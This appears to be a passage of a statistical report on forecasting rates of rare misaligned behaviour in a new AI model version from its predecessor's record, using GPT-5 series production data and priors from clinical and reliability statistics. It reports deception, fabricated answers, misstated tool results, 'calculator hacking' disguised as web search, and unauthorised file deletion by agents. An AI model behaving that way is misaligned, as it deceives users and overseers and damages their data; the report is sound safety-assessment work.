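Williams and colleagues give production rates for the two earlier steps in nine categories of disallowed content. The table shows the same calculation for each step.

| Step | Nine categories | Without extremism | Without extremism, chance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 1.20 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

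Extremism dominates the first row, rising 17.9 times from a rate of 0.1 per 100,000. That rate would produce only 0.2 events in 200,000 conversations, another sign that the graded samples were larger than the stated number of conversations. Without extremism, the first step still has nearly twice the spread of the other two. Sexual content involving minors rose 3.9 times, hate 3.3 times and harassment 2.2 times, while violent wrongdoing fell by almost half. A difference in spread that large between two sets of eight categories could just about arise by chance, so it is unclear from this series whether the spread is stable. An assessor with only the last two steps would have estimated the spread at about half the first step's value.

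Changes between successive versions seem to accumulate. Across the eight categories, the direct change from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 has a spread of 0.94, and three independent steps of the sizes above would give 0.95. The hate rate, taken by itself, looks like movement around a fixed level, going from 11.4 per 100,000 to 38.0, 17.8 and then 39.0. If changes do accumulate, a record from three versions back would be a worse guide than the last one, with an expected spread √3 times as large.

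The table probably understates the spread for the file-deleting agent, because its data include disallowed content, where rates have changed less between versions than in the other categories. Unauthorised deletion has more in common with inventing tool results than with writing hateful text. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the spread after correcting for chance was 0.84 for the nine categories outside disallowed content and 0.42 for disallowed content excluding extremism.

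There is also evidence that deception changed a lot between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the step where disallowed content changed least. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that monitors flagged 7.7% of GPT-5.1's production replies as deceptive and 1.6% of GPT-5.2's, a fall of nearly five times. These monitors were different from the later graders and ran on live traffic before release. The later rates for GPT-5.2's deceptive categories add up to only about 0.9%, so a ratio between versions is safe only when the same instrument has measured both.

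The same system card shows that an average rate can fall while the rate in a particular situation rises. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts and required only an answer, GPT-5.1 made up an answer 34% of the time and GPT-5.2 89%. A customer whose work often creates that situation could have seen more deception from GPT-5.2, even though it was less deceptive overall.

### Variation while the model stays the same

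A log change between two versions also includes everything else that changed between the two sampling periods. Williams and colleagues examined this by comparing weekly rates within each deployment, leaving out GPT-5.4 because its data covered too short a time. For the median category, the rate varied more within a deployment than between adjacent ones. Above the 75th percentile, it varied more between deployments, so the largest changes tended to come with a new version.

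Part of the weekly variation must be chance. The GPT-5.1 sample has about 50,000 conversations a week, so a behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear about five times. The log ratio between two such weeks would then have a standard deviation of 0.63 from chance alone, which is a factor of 1.9. Williams and colleagues also warn that updates to the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives its model, confound the comparison. A single version may behave like several if its instructions change while it is in use.

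Attributing a moderate change to the model would therefore be a mistake. Harassment rose from 56 to 63 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and a different mix of users could easily explain the increase. The GPT-5.2 sample runs from 11 December to 31 January and includes the year-end holidays, whereas the GPT-5.4 sample covers two weeks in March. A tripling in misstated tool results is harder to explain that way, but the rates alone are not enough to establish the cause.

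A forecast of the deployed rate should include the extra variation in τ, because the successor will also meet new users and new instructions, but a comparison of both versions on the same tasks should leave it out, because only the model differs. A developer with enough weekly data could isolate the variance due to the model by estimating the variance between periods of one deployment and subtracting it from the variance between versions. For the median category in the GPT-5 series, little variance might remain after this subtraction.

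Williams and colleagues suggest from the weekly figures that conversations from the latest weeks may forecast a new deployment better than a long historical sample. It might therefore be worth splitting the predecessor's 1,000,000 tasks by date before applying a discount. If 15 of the 20 deletions came in the last 250,000 tasks, the recent rate is 6 per 100,000, three times the average, and the assessor should start from that rate or find out what changed.

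### Behaviours with no earlier rate

Calculator hacking, in which the model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while presenting this as a web search, first appeared in GPT-5.1. The log change from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 can't be calculated because GPT-5 had no rate to compare against.

Smoothing avoids the division by zero but does not give a meaningful answer. If GPT-5 showed no cases in 200,000 conversations, adding half an event gives a rate of 0.25 per 100,000. If it showed none in 2 million, the smoothed rate would be 0.025 per 100,000, and the apparent increase in GPT-5.1 would be ten times as large. The estimated increase would therefore depend mainly on how much GPT-5 data the developer had collected.

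OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the same research, reports that calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the series. This implies a rate above the 322 per 100,000 for fabricated facts in GPT-5.4. By GPT-5.2 the rate of calculator hacking had fallen to 11 per 100,000, a drop of at least 29 times. That change alone would have pushed the spread across the nine categories outside disallowed content to 1.1, even if the other eight had not changed.

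The same problem arises when the predecessor's record is clean, because a τ estimated from behaviours that already existed does not cover the possibility that retraining introduces a new one, as happened with calculator hacking. In the clean variant of the file-deletion case, the old record puts the predecessor's rate below about 0.2 per 100,000, and tripling that bound gives only 0.6. An assessor who relies on τ would therefore expect the successor to remain safe, even if retraining had introduced deletion as a new behaviour.

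An assessor would need a separate probability that a new version introduces a new misaligned behaviour, and the GPT-5 series offers only three version changes from which to estimate it. Williams and colleagues know of a new misaligned behaviour in one of the three, which is compatible with a true frequency anywhere from under 1% to about 90%. Their audit could also miss rare new behaviours. For GPT-5.4, with 700,000 conversations, they put the detection limit at about 3 per 100,000, which is above the predecessor's rate of file deletion. The audit covered ChatGPT, so a new behaviour in an agent with access to users' files could go unnoticed at an even higher rate.

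### How far the spread carries

All the evidence discussed so far comes from one developer and one model family. Williams and colleagues also excluded business and API traffic, coding agents, and conversations with attached files. Their misalignment labels depend partly on the model's written reasoning, so a successor that reasons less openly could seem to have improved.

The rates are also mostly higher than those that matter for severe harm. OpenAI puts the limit of its simulation method at about 1 in 200,000 messages. In the GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 data, the 11 behaviours with a starting rate below 20 per 100,000 had a corrected spread of 0.83, compared with 0.53 for the nine more common ones. The difference could be chance, but the data don't show that rare behaviours change less between versions. File deletion, at 2 per 100,000, is rarer than every category except extremism.

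A test series from a second developer shows larger changes. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the failure rate on a test of destructive actions as 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. The rate fell to about a third of its previous value with the first change of version and about a tenth with the second, which gives a spread of 1.8 from two log changes. The behaviour is similar to file deletion, but this kind of test puts the model in situations where failure is likely, and failure rates can change much more there than in ordinary use.

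The GPT-5 data allow a check on that, because OpenAI also runs its models on difficult prompts taken from real use. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the spread across the eight disallowed-content categories other than extremism was 1.18 on those prompts and 0.41 in production. Failures involving sexual content and minors fell from 8.7% to 0.9% on the difficult prompts, while the production rate fell only from 9.4 to 7.2 per 100,000. A spread estimated from the test scores would have been almost three times the production spread. Anthropic's figures do not show that τ is 1.8 for its models, but they give little reason to think it is smaller than OpenAI's.

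More data may come from OpenAI. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI again estimated disallowed-content rates on production-like traffic before release, and its card for GPT-5.6 has a section on forecasting changes in those rates. These forecasts could extend the series only once they are followed by measured rates from the same graders.

Until then, an assessor could use 0.7 for the file-deleting agent and repeat the estimate with 1.1, the top of the interval from the 20 categories. At 1.1, the chance that the successor's rate has at least tripled rises from 6% to 16%, and the 95% range widens to 0.2–17 per 100,000.

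## Partial pooling across a series of versions

An assessor who has an estimate of τ does not have to choose a discount weight by judgement, because the spread between versions determines how much weight an older record should get. A hierarchical model calculates this by treating the versions' rates as draws from a shared probability distribution. Fitting the model gives partial pooling, in which each version's estimate moves towards the others, and moves further the more alike the versions tend to be.

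### The model step by step

For a predecessor and a successor, the model works as follows:

- Each version has its own rate λ and its own Poisson count of events.
- The model works with the log rate, θ = ln λ.
- The successor's log rate equals the predecessor's plus a change, which comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation τ.
- The successor's own results then update this prediction.

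In the file-deletion case, the predecessor's 20 events give its log rate a variance of about 1/20, or 0.05. If τ² = 0.5, which is close to the spread of 0.7 in the GPT-5 data, the variance of the successor's log rate before testing is 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55. The median prediction is 2 deletions per 100,000 tasks, with a 95% range from 0.5 to 8.6. After the successor's 1 deletion in 50,000 tasks, the mean is 2.2 and the upper bound is 4.8, which is between the 2.8 from full pooling and the 7.8 from ignoring the predecessor.

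The effect of pooling is easier to see when the two versions' records disagree. Suppose the successor had deleted files 3 times in 50,000 tasks, a raw rate of 6 per 100,000. The log of a count of 3 has a variance of about 1/3, so the new data have a precision (one divided by the variance) of about 3. The prediction from the old data has a variance of 0.55, so its precision is 1.8. Averaging the two log rates, weighted by precision, gives an estimate of 4.0 per 100,000. The estimate would be 2.3 with τ = 0 and 5.1 with τ = 1.4.

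The bound's 95% coverage is an average over many version changes of the kind that τ describes. If a particular successor's rate has tripled, the bound will still often be too low, as it was with a fixed weight of 0.1. Unlike the fixed weight, the partial-pooling model allows for a tripling, with a probability of about 6%.

### Exchangeable and ordered versions

With more than two versions, the assessor has to decide how the rates are related. The textbook hierarchical model treats them as exchangeable. It assumes that every version's log rate comes from the same normal distribution, regardless of release order. An ordered model instead assumes that each version's log rate equals the previous version's plus some change, so the changes accumulate over successive releases.

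Littlewood and Wright (1996), in *Reliability prediction of a software product using testing data from other products*, built an exchangeable model for safety-critical software. Its main assumption, which they describe as a kind of indifference, is that before seeing any failure counts, the assessor has no reason to expect one product to be more reliable than another. They mention that the model could instead assume an ordering, such as rising reliability, but chose the simpler version. Assessors of AI models are rarely indifferent in this way, because the newest model usually shares more of its training with its immediate predecessor than with a model from a year earlier.

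The two models can give quite different forecasts. Across the four GPT-5 versions, the rate of hateful content had a geometric mean of about 23 per 100,000, and the last version's rate was 39. An exchangeable model would centre its forecast for the next version on about 23, and an ordered model on 39.

Changes in that series seem to accumulate from one version to the next, which favours the ordered model over the exchangeable one. But this is a single series, and its categories may have moved together. An intermediate model would start each version from the previous one and let it drift part of the way back to a common average, but it needs another parameter, which could hardly be estimated from four versions.

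Ordering also limits what a long history can add. Suppose the version before the predecessor also has 20 events. With τ² = 0.5, the predecessor alone is worth 1.82 events of direct evidence on the successor, by the calculation in the next part. Adding the earlier version raises this to 1.83. The older record matters only when the predecessor has few events of its own. If the predecessor had 2 events instead of 20, adding the earlier version would raise the value from 1.0 to 1.3 events.

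Military testers also work with a series of changed versions. Fronczyk, Dickinson and colleagues at the US Institute for Defense Analyses used a hierarchical model to combine three phases of testing on the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle. Engineers typically make fixes between phases, so each phase tests a somewhat different vehicle. In a model for such data, each type of failure can have its own starting rate, which is multiplied by a factor after each round of fixes, and the factors for all types come from one distribution. An AI developer could treat types of misbehaviour the same way, and so estimate τ from dozens of changes instead of two or three.

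### From the spread to a discount weight

The hierarchical model and the power prior both discount the same earlier data, so one can be translated into the other. Here x0 denotes the predecessor's number of events.

- The power prior counts a0·x0 events, so the variance of its log rate is about 1/(a0·x0).
- The hierarchical model predicts the successor's log rate with a variance of 1/x0 + τ².
- Setting the two equal and solving for a0 gives a0 = 1/(1 + x0·τ²).

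For the file-deleting agent, with 20 events and τ² = 0.5, the weight is 1/11, or 0.09, so the old record counts as 1.8 events in 91,000 tasks. With these values, the power-prior formula gives the same upper bound as the full hierarchical calculation, 4.8, and a slightly higher mean, 2.4.

Chen and Ibrahim (2006), in *The Relationship Between the Power Prior and Hierarchical Models*, proved the corresponding result for normally distributed data. Their formula is a0 = 1/(1 + 2τ²n0/σ0²), where n0 is the size of the old study and σ0² is the variance of a single observation. The precision of the old estimate is n0/σ0², which for a log rate is the number of events. The formula includes a 2 because they define τ as the standard deviation of each study's true value around a common average, so the difference between two studies' true values has variance 2τ². In this report, τ is the standard deviation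 of the change itself, so the 2 drops out.

The match is exact only for normal data with a flat prior on the common average. Chen and Ibrahim extend it to other models, including those for counts, as an approximation that holds when both the old and new samples are large. A successor with one event is far from meeting that condition. The two bounds agree in the file-deletion case partly because the half event in the initial prior happens to offset differences in the shape of the two distributions.

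They also tested the formula on two trials of the AIDS drug zidovudine, an older one with 823 patients and a newer one with 183. The formula gave the older trial a weight of 0.415. With that weight, the power prior gave a treatment effect of −0.344, close to the −0.336 from the hierarchical model, whereas the newer trial alone gave −0.057.

A fixed percentage therefore implies a different amount of change between versions depending on how many events were recorded. Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Power priors for replication studies*, where they describe a0 as a relative measure of how much studies differ because converting it to τ requires the variance of the old estimate. A weight of 0.1 on 20 events implies τ = 0.67, or typical changes by a factor of about 2. The same weight implies a typical factor of only 1.2 on 200 events, and of 8 on 2 events. A company that always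 counted old data at 10% would in effect be assuming that its models change less whenever it collects more data.

### The most an old record can be worth

Multiplying the weight by the number of events, x0, gives the number of events the old record counts for, x0/(1 + x0·τ²). As x0 grows, this number approaches 1/τ² but never exceeds it.

| Events in the old record | Worth at τ = 0.3 | Worth at τ = 0.7 | Worth at τ = 1.4 |
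|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 7.1 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 10.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| No limit | 11.1 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

If the predecessor of the file-deleting agent had 200 events in 10 million tasks, the weight at τ² = 0.5 would fall to 0.01 and the upper bound would be 4.7, compared with 4.8 for a record a tenth as long. An assessor who kept the old weight of 0.09 would report an upper bound of 2.9. The ceiling exists because more data on the predecessor only makes the predecessor's rate more certain, and most of the uncertainty is about how much the successor has changed.

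It also shows when the successor's own record starts to outweigh the predecessor's. At τ = 0.7, two events from the successor carry at least as much weight as any number of events from the predecessor. At a rate of 2 deletions per 100,000 tasks, the successor would need about 100,000 tasks to produce two events.

Clinical statisticians found the same limit when using control patients from earlier trials. *Summarizing historical information on controls in clinical trials* (2010) identifies variation between trials as the main determinant of how many new patients the old ones are worth, and calls the upper limit the "prior maximum sample size". In a multiple sclerosis example from Gsteiger, Neuenschwander and colleagues (2013), nine earlier trials with 1,936 control patients were worth about 45 new patients, or 2% of their number. Five trials of a more uniform group, with only 412 control patients,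 were worth more, about 63, because the trials differed less from each other.

For AI versions, this suggests that a developer might gain more from a short record under closely matched conditions than from a long one that mixes users, tools and system prompts. Halving τ quadruples the ceiling in the formula. Part of the spread between versions comes from differences in use, as the weekly rates in the GPT-5 data showed, so it should be possible to reduce τ somewhat.

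Several older versions can raise the ceiling if the versions are exchangeable. For three versions with 20 events each, and with the typical difference between any two versions still at τ² = 0.5, Chen and Ibrahim's formula for multiple datasets gives each a weight of 0.048. Together they are worth 2.9 events, versus 1.8 for one version. Even infinitely many versions with unlimited records would be worth only 4 events, twice the ceiling for a single version. Under the ordered model, the three versions together are worth 1.8 events, so the choice of model matters more than the additional data.

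Littlewood and Wright reached a similar conclusion for software. Their numerical results suggest that experience with earlier products can only modestly improve confidence in a new one, even when those products were very dependable. They say they would be suspicious of any change to their assumptions that led to much higher confidence.

### A predecessor with no events

The formula fails for the clean variant, in which neither version has deleted any files. With x0 = 0 it gives a0 = 1 whatever τ is, so the old record would get full weight even if rates typically changed tenfold between versions. The derivation approximates the variance of a log count as 1/x0, which is infinite when there are no events. Chen and Ibrahim's result for non-normal data does not help, because it requires large samples.

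The hierarchical model still works if the predecessor's rate has a proper distribution. With the Gamma(0.5, 0) prior, a million clean tasks give the predecessor's rate a Gamma(0.5, 1,000,000) distribution. Applying a change with τ² = 0.5 and then updating with the successor's 50,000 clean tasks gives an upper bound of 0.24 per 100,000. Raising τ to 1.4 increases the bound to only about 0.37. Full pooling gives 0.18, and ignoring the predecessor gives 3.8.

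The formula's answer was not far off because a clean record already leaves the log rate very uncertain. Its standard deviation is 2.2, or a factor of about 9, and adding a spread of 0.7 raises this only to 2.3. The predecessor's rate is probably tiny, and it would still be tiny if it doubled or tripled.

This is reassuring only if every change multiplies an existing rate, which leaves out new behaviours such as calculator hacking. An assessor could allow for these by assigning some probability to the old record being irrelevant. If that probability were 10%, about 10% of the distribution would be close to the no-pooling distribution, and the bound would depend mostly on how likely the assessor thought a new behaviour was.

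### Choosing a prior for the spread

The calculations so far treat τ as known. In practice the assessor has to estimate it, and a short series of versions gives a very imprecise estimate. Four versions give three log changes. Even if testers had measured all three perfectly and their spread was 0.7, a 95% confidence interval for τ would run from 0.4 to 2.6, and the ceiling on the old record would be anywhere from 6 events down to 0.15. With two versions there is one change, and the interval runs from 0.45 to 32 times the size of that change.

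Collecting more tasks from each version does not narrow these intervals much. Pawel and colleagues note that information about the spread depends on the number of studies, not the number of samples within them. Littlewood and Wright saw the same difficulty in software, where assessors need some data on many products but are likely to have a lot of data on only a few.

A Bayesian assessor therefore needs a prior for τ, and with so few versions the prior largely determines the answer. *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) considers a uniform prior, in which every value of τ from zero upwards is equally likely. With only one or two groups, this prior doesn't give a proper posterior distribution, and in effect τ is infinite and there is no pooling. Three groups are enough for a proper posterior, but with four or five Gelman still worries that τ will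 come out too high. A uniform prior on the logarithm of τ has the opposite problem. It puts infinite weight near zero, and the posterior keeps that weight because no data can rule out a spread of exactly zero.

For a long time, many analysts used an inverse-gamma prior on τ² because it made computation easy, and set its parameters close to zero so that it would have little influence. Gelman shows that its influence is large. In his example, on the effects of coaching for a college admission test in eight schools, a uniform prior allowed a spread between schools of up to about 20 points, while an inverse-gamma prior with both parameters equal to 1 reduced the spread and increased pooling. In a risk estimate, that would mean trusting the older version more because of a prior chosen for convenience. The weight of 0.415 in the AIDS example also rests on an inverse-gamma prior, and with only two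 trials the data could do little to offset the prior's influence.

Gelman recommends the half-t family, the positive half of a t distribution, when there are few groups. Its best-known member is the half-Cauchy, which peaks at zero and has a tail that falls off slowly. Because of this tail, the estimate of τ can still be high if versions differ a lot. *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) reports simulations in which half-t priors gave less biased estimates of the spread than inverse-gamma priors in most settings. Such priors are often called weakly informative, which in Gelman's definition means that they deliberately contain less information than the analyst has. *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (Röver, Bender and colleagues, 2020) considers priors of this kind for meta-analysis, which combines the results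 of separate trials.

The other common choice is a half-normal prior, the positive half of a bell curve. *Summarizing empirical information on between-study heterogeneity for Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis* (2022) describes it as probably the most common one. Its tail falls off quickly, so it almost rules out values of τ several times larger than its scale. The table shows the file-deletion case under both types of prior. A half-normal's scale is about one and a half times its median, and a half-Cauchy's scale equals its median.

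| Assumption about τ | Median of the prior | Upper bound per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.3 | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| Half-normal, scale 0.7 | 0.5 | 4.1 |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 0.7 | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 1.4 | 1.4 | 4.7 |
| Fixed at 0.7 | – | 4.8 |
| Uniform | – | 6.0 |

At the same scale, the two shapes give almost the same bound, 4.1 and 4.3. The scale matters more. A developer with a limit of 4 per 100,000 would pass with a half-normal prior of scale 0.3 and fail with one of scale 0.7. (The uniform prior gives 6.0, not the 7.8 from ignoring the predecessor, because a flat prior on the log rate leaves out the half event in Gamma(0.5, 0).)

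The successor's results are not enough to establish which row is right. The chance of seeing exactly 1 deletion in 50,000 tasks is 36% if τ is 0, 29% if it is 0.7 and 21% if it is 1.4. Those probabilities are too close to shift the prior much.

Allowing for uncertainty usually widens an estimate, but fixing τ at 0.7 gives a higher bound than either prior with a scale of 0.7, because both priors peak at zero and so treat small changes between versions as most likely. An assessor who believes that retraining always changes behaviour somewhat should use a prior that peaks away from zero, or fix τ at a few values and report each result.

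A large τ can also be the less cautious choice. If the predecessor had deleted files 200 times in a million tasks and the successor had never done so in 50,000, full pooling would give a bound of about 21 per 100,000, while ignoring the predecessor would give 3.8 per 100,000. A high τ would then help the developer by discarding the predecessor's bad record. The assessor should therefore choose the prior before seeing the successor's results.

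*Summarizing empirical information on between-study heterogeneity for Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis* shows how to base the prior for between-study spread on data. It models each past meta-analysis's spread as a draw from a half-normal distribution whose scale is unknown. Fitting this model to many past analyses gives a distribution for the spread in the next one. The same could be done for AI models if developers published behaviour rates for successive versions of many model families. So far the GPT-5 series is almost the only source, and the spread within one family is little evidence of how much spreads vary between families.

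### Uses in rocketry and AI evaluation

*A hierarchical model for estimating the early reliability of complex systems* (Johnson, Moosman and Cotter, 2005) presents a model for systems, such as new rockets, that have few or no results of their own. It draws on results from comparable systems built by other manufacturers. Pooling these equally would mix experienced manufacturers with first-time ones, so the model includes a "quality" index that allows it to treat the two groups separately.

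An AI assessor could use a similar index to separate minor updates from full retraining, since a patch to a system prompt probably changes behaviour less than a new base model does. However, the assessor would then have fewer changes from which to estimate the spread in each group. The GPT-5 series has three steps, so at least one group would contain at most one step. The assessor would need data from several model families to support the index, as Johnson and colleagues had from several manufacturers.

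The UK AI Security Institute has applied hierarchical models to AI evaluation. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present a general framework for analysing test results with a nested structure, such as repeated attempts at the same task within a larger set of tasks. They say it is needed partly because testing the most advanced systems is expensive.

*HiBayES* is about the structure within a set of test results, but that structure also affects comparisons between versions. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with other methods on question-and-answer benchmarks and a benchmark for agents. Methods that ignored the nesting gave biased estimates, which could make two models look significantly different when they are not, so an assessor who estimated τ from such results could overstate it.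 The cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results, accounted for the nesting, but its estimates changed substantially with the amount of data. The hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. The paper also finds that hierarchical models remain largely absent from AI evaluation practice. Its code is part of the open-source HiBayES package.

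Nesting would also change the file-deletion estimate. Suppose the predecessor's 20 deletions happened at four companies, five at each, and each group of five had a single cause. The record would then be closer to 4 independent events than 20, and with τ² = 0.5 it would count as 1.3 events instead of 1.8. The successor's single deletion might likewise be the first of several at one company. A model with one level for companies and another for versions could account for this clustering, but its estimate of the spread between versions would still depend on how many versions there are.

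## Letting the new version's own results set the weight

With a fixed discount, or a spread estimated in advance, the assessor decides how much weight to give the predecessor's record before the successor has run any tasks. That weight stays the same even if the successor then deletes files ten times as often as expected. A family of statistical methods called dynamic borrowing reduces the weight when old and new results disagree, a situation statisticians call prior-data conflict.

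Lesaffre, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *A review of dynamic borrowing methods with applications in pharmaceutical research*, report that these methods are increasingly popular with drug companies because they can reduce trial costs. When applied to AI models, each method has a setting that stands in for knowledge of how much the model has changed, although the methods appeal to assessors because they seem not to require that knowledge. When a behaviour is rare, the setting largely determines the answer.

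### Testing for a difference before pooling

The simplest method is test-then-pool. The assessor chooses a significance test and a p-value cut-off, usually 0.05, then tests whether the old and new rates differ. If the p-value is below the cut-off, the assessor uses only the new data. Otherwise, the assessor pools the two records in full.

In the file-deletion case, the successor has run 50,000 of the 1,050,000 tasks, so if the two versions have the same rate, each deletion has a 1 in 21 chance of being the successor's. If the successor has made three deletions and the predecessor 20, the chance that three or more of the 23 would be the successor's is 9%, so the assessor pools the two records. If the successor has made four, the equivalent chance is 2.5%, and the assessor discards the predecessor's record. That one extra deletion raises the upper bound from 3.0 to 16.9 per 100,000 tasks.

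The jump is larger in the clean variant. A single deletion by the successor gives a p-value of 1/21, or 4.8%, which is just low enough to discard a million clean tasks and raise the bound from 0.18 to 7.8.

A test that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one. If the successor's rate has tripled, it will show four or more deletions only 35% of the time, and in the other 65% the assessor wrongly pools two records whose underlying rates differ.

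*Including historical data in the analysis of clinical trials*, by van Rosmalen, Dejardin and colleagues, reanalyses a leukaemia trial using control patients from two earlier trials by the same group. On its own, the new trial gave a hazard ratio of 1.12, meaning slightly more deaths among treated patients. The test for a difference between trials gave p = 0.22, so test-then-pool included the earlier controls, and the hazard ratio fell to 0.94. Neither hazard ratio was statistically significant. A different test, which compared the control groups after adjusting for age, gave p = 0.035 and would have excluded the earlier controls.

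### Putting a prior on the discount weight

The normalized power prior treats the discount weight a0 as one more unknown quantity, with its own prior distribution:

normalized power prior = [(likelihood of the old data)^a0 × initial prior ÷ C(a0)] × prior for a0

C(a0) is the total of the numerator over all possible rates, so the distribution over rates adds up to one for each value of a0. Ye, Han and colleagues explain in *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* why an earlier version without C(a0) went wrong. Analysts normally drop constants from a likelihood because they cancel later, but a constant raised to the power a0 doesn't cancel. In the file-deletion case, the constant in the Poisson formula has more than 100 digits, so the estimated weight would depend on whether the analyst included it. Lesaffre and colleagues add that in simulations the earlier version tended to push the weight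 towards zero whether or not the data agreed.

With C(a0) in place, the successor's results favour the values of a0 whose power prior gave the observed count the highest probability. The usual prior for a0 is uniform from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.5. In the file-deletion case, the average after testing is:

- about 0.50 if the successor deletes no files
- 0.52 if it deletes files once, which gives an upper bound of about 3.5 per 100,000
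- 0.31 if it deletes files five times

Five or more deletions would occur only 0.4% of the time at the predecessor's rate, yet the predecessor's record keeps almost a third of its weight.

More data would not fix this satisfactorily. Shen, Carvalho and colleagues prove in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* that as both records grow, the weight goes to zero for any fixed difference between them, however small. But even if the records agree exactly, the weight does not go to one. With a uniform prior and an old record 20 times the size of the new one, the average weight under their formula levels off at 0.52, which it had already reached after a single deletion.

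Shen and colleagues propose a method for choosing the prior for a0. The analyst sets the largest tolerable difference between old and new results. A computer searches for the beta distribution (from a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) that puts the weight near one when the results agree and near zero when they differ by that maximum. A second criterion instead minimises the average squared error of the final estimate in the same two situations. In simulations with 30 old and 30 new observations, priors chosen by the second criterion reduced squared error by 5% to 12% compared with the uniform prior.

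The two criteria can give quite different weights. For a melanoma trial whose result conflicted with an earlier one, the first led to a prior with an average weight of about 0.3 and the second to one of about 0.65. The choice of prior can also change the conclusion. When Shen and colleagues combined a lupus trial in 92 children with trials in 1,125 adults, most of the priors they tried gave a clear benefit, but one concentrated near zero gave an interval that included no effect. For an AI model, setting a maximum tolerable difference means stating how large a change in the behaviour rate would make the old record irrelevant, which is much the same judgement as choosing a0 or τ.

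### Centring the new rate on the old one

A commensurate prior puts the uncertainty on the size of the change instead of on the weight:

log of new rate ~ Normal(log of old rate, τ²), with a prior distribution for τ

This is the ordered model for two versions from the previous section, with τ unknown. Van Rosmalen and colleagues point out that if the analyst sets τ in advance, the model becomes a method that Stuart Pocock proposed in 1976 for cases with too few earlier trials to estimate τ. When τ is unknown, the assessor chooses a prior for it, and in the file-deletion case that choice moved the bound from 3.4 to 6.0.

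One version of the method uses a "spike and slab" prior, in which τ is either 0.07 or above 0.71. In the leukaemia data, it put essentially all the probability on 0.07. A partial-pooling model fitted to the same data estimated the spread between trials at anywhere from 0.01 to 0.65. The spike-and-slab prior excludes most of that range, so the method has to treat a moderate difference between trials as almost none.

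### Mixing the old record with a vague prior

The robust mixture combines two priors:

prior = w × (distribution from the old data) + (1 − w) × (vague distribution)

In the US drug regulator's draft guidance on Bayesian trials, the FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), such a weight represents the probability that a source of data applies. The assessor chooses w and the vague distribution, and the new results then update w:

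new w = w × m_old ÷ [w × m_old + (1 − w) × m_vague]

Here m_old and m_vague are the probabilities that each prior gave to the count that occurred. Suppose the assessor starts with w = 0.8 on the predecessor's distribution, Gamma(20.5, 1,000,000), and 0.2 on a vague Gamma(1, 50,000). If the successor deletes files five times, where the old record led one to expect one deletion, the calculation runs as follows:

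- The old-data prior gave five deletions a probability of 0.43%.
- The vague prior gave them 1.56%.
- The new weight is 0.8 × 0.0043 ÷ (0.8 × 0.0043 + 0.2 × 0.0156), or 0.52.

The table gives the result for other counts, with upper bounds per 100,000 tasks.

| Deletions in 50,000 tasks | Weight on old data | Bound, mixture | Bound, test-then-pool | Bound, ignoring predecessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
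| 0 | 0.75 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 14.1 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 7.1 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 9.2 | 19.7 | 19.7 |

The mixture avoids the sudden jump of test-then-pool, but it adjusts slowly. After five deletions the upper bound is only 9.2 per 100,000, below the raw rate of 10. The weight falls so little because the vague prior also gave five deletions little probability. Its mean is 2 per 100,000, the same as the predecessor's rate.

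A wider vague prior would help after five deletions but hurt after few. With Gamma(1, 10,000), whose mean is 10 per 100,000, five deletions lower the weight to 0.20, but a single deletion raises it from 0.80 to 0.91. The wider the vague prior, the less probability it gives to a test with few deletions, and the more such a test counts in favour of the old data. The automotive engineers' knowledge factor has the same fault in an extreme form.

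In the clean variant, the same starting weight of 0.8 rises to 0.89 after a clean test, and the bound is 0.82 per 100,000. One deletion cuts the weight to 0.27 and raises the bound to 4.4, because the predecessor's million clean tasks made any deletion unlikely. So the mixture responds well to a new behaviour, provided the behaviour turns up in the test.

### Too few events to show a change

All four methods detect a change only through the successor's count, which carries little information when the behaviour is rare. If the successor's rate has tripled to 6 per 100,000, the test will still produce one deletion or none 20% of the time. The mixture then raises or barely lowers the weight on the old record, and its bound is 3.0 or 2.7, half the true rate or less. With three deletions or fewer, which happens 65% of the time, the bound is still below 6. A fixed weight of 0.1 gives a bound below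 the true rate 42% of the time, so the adaptive method does worse here.

A single tripling might be an unfair test, since most version changes are smaller. If we instead average over changes of the size seen in the GPT-5 series, with τ = 0.7 and the predecessor's rate taken as exactly 2 per 100,000, the mixture's 95% bound is too low for about 18% of new versions, compared with about 6% for the fixed weight of 0.1. The difference comes mostly from the mixture's starting weight of 0.8 on the predecessor's data, which is far higher than τ = 0.7 justifies and which one or two events cannot correct.

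A larger test would solve the problem, but it would also make the old record matter less. With 200,000 tasks, test-then-pool would detect a tripling 84% of the time instead of 35%. The successor would then have about 12 deletions of its own, while the predecessor's whole record would be worth at most two deletions at τ = 0.7.

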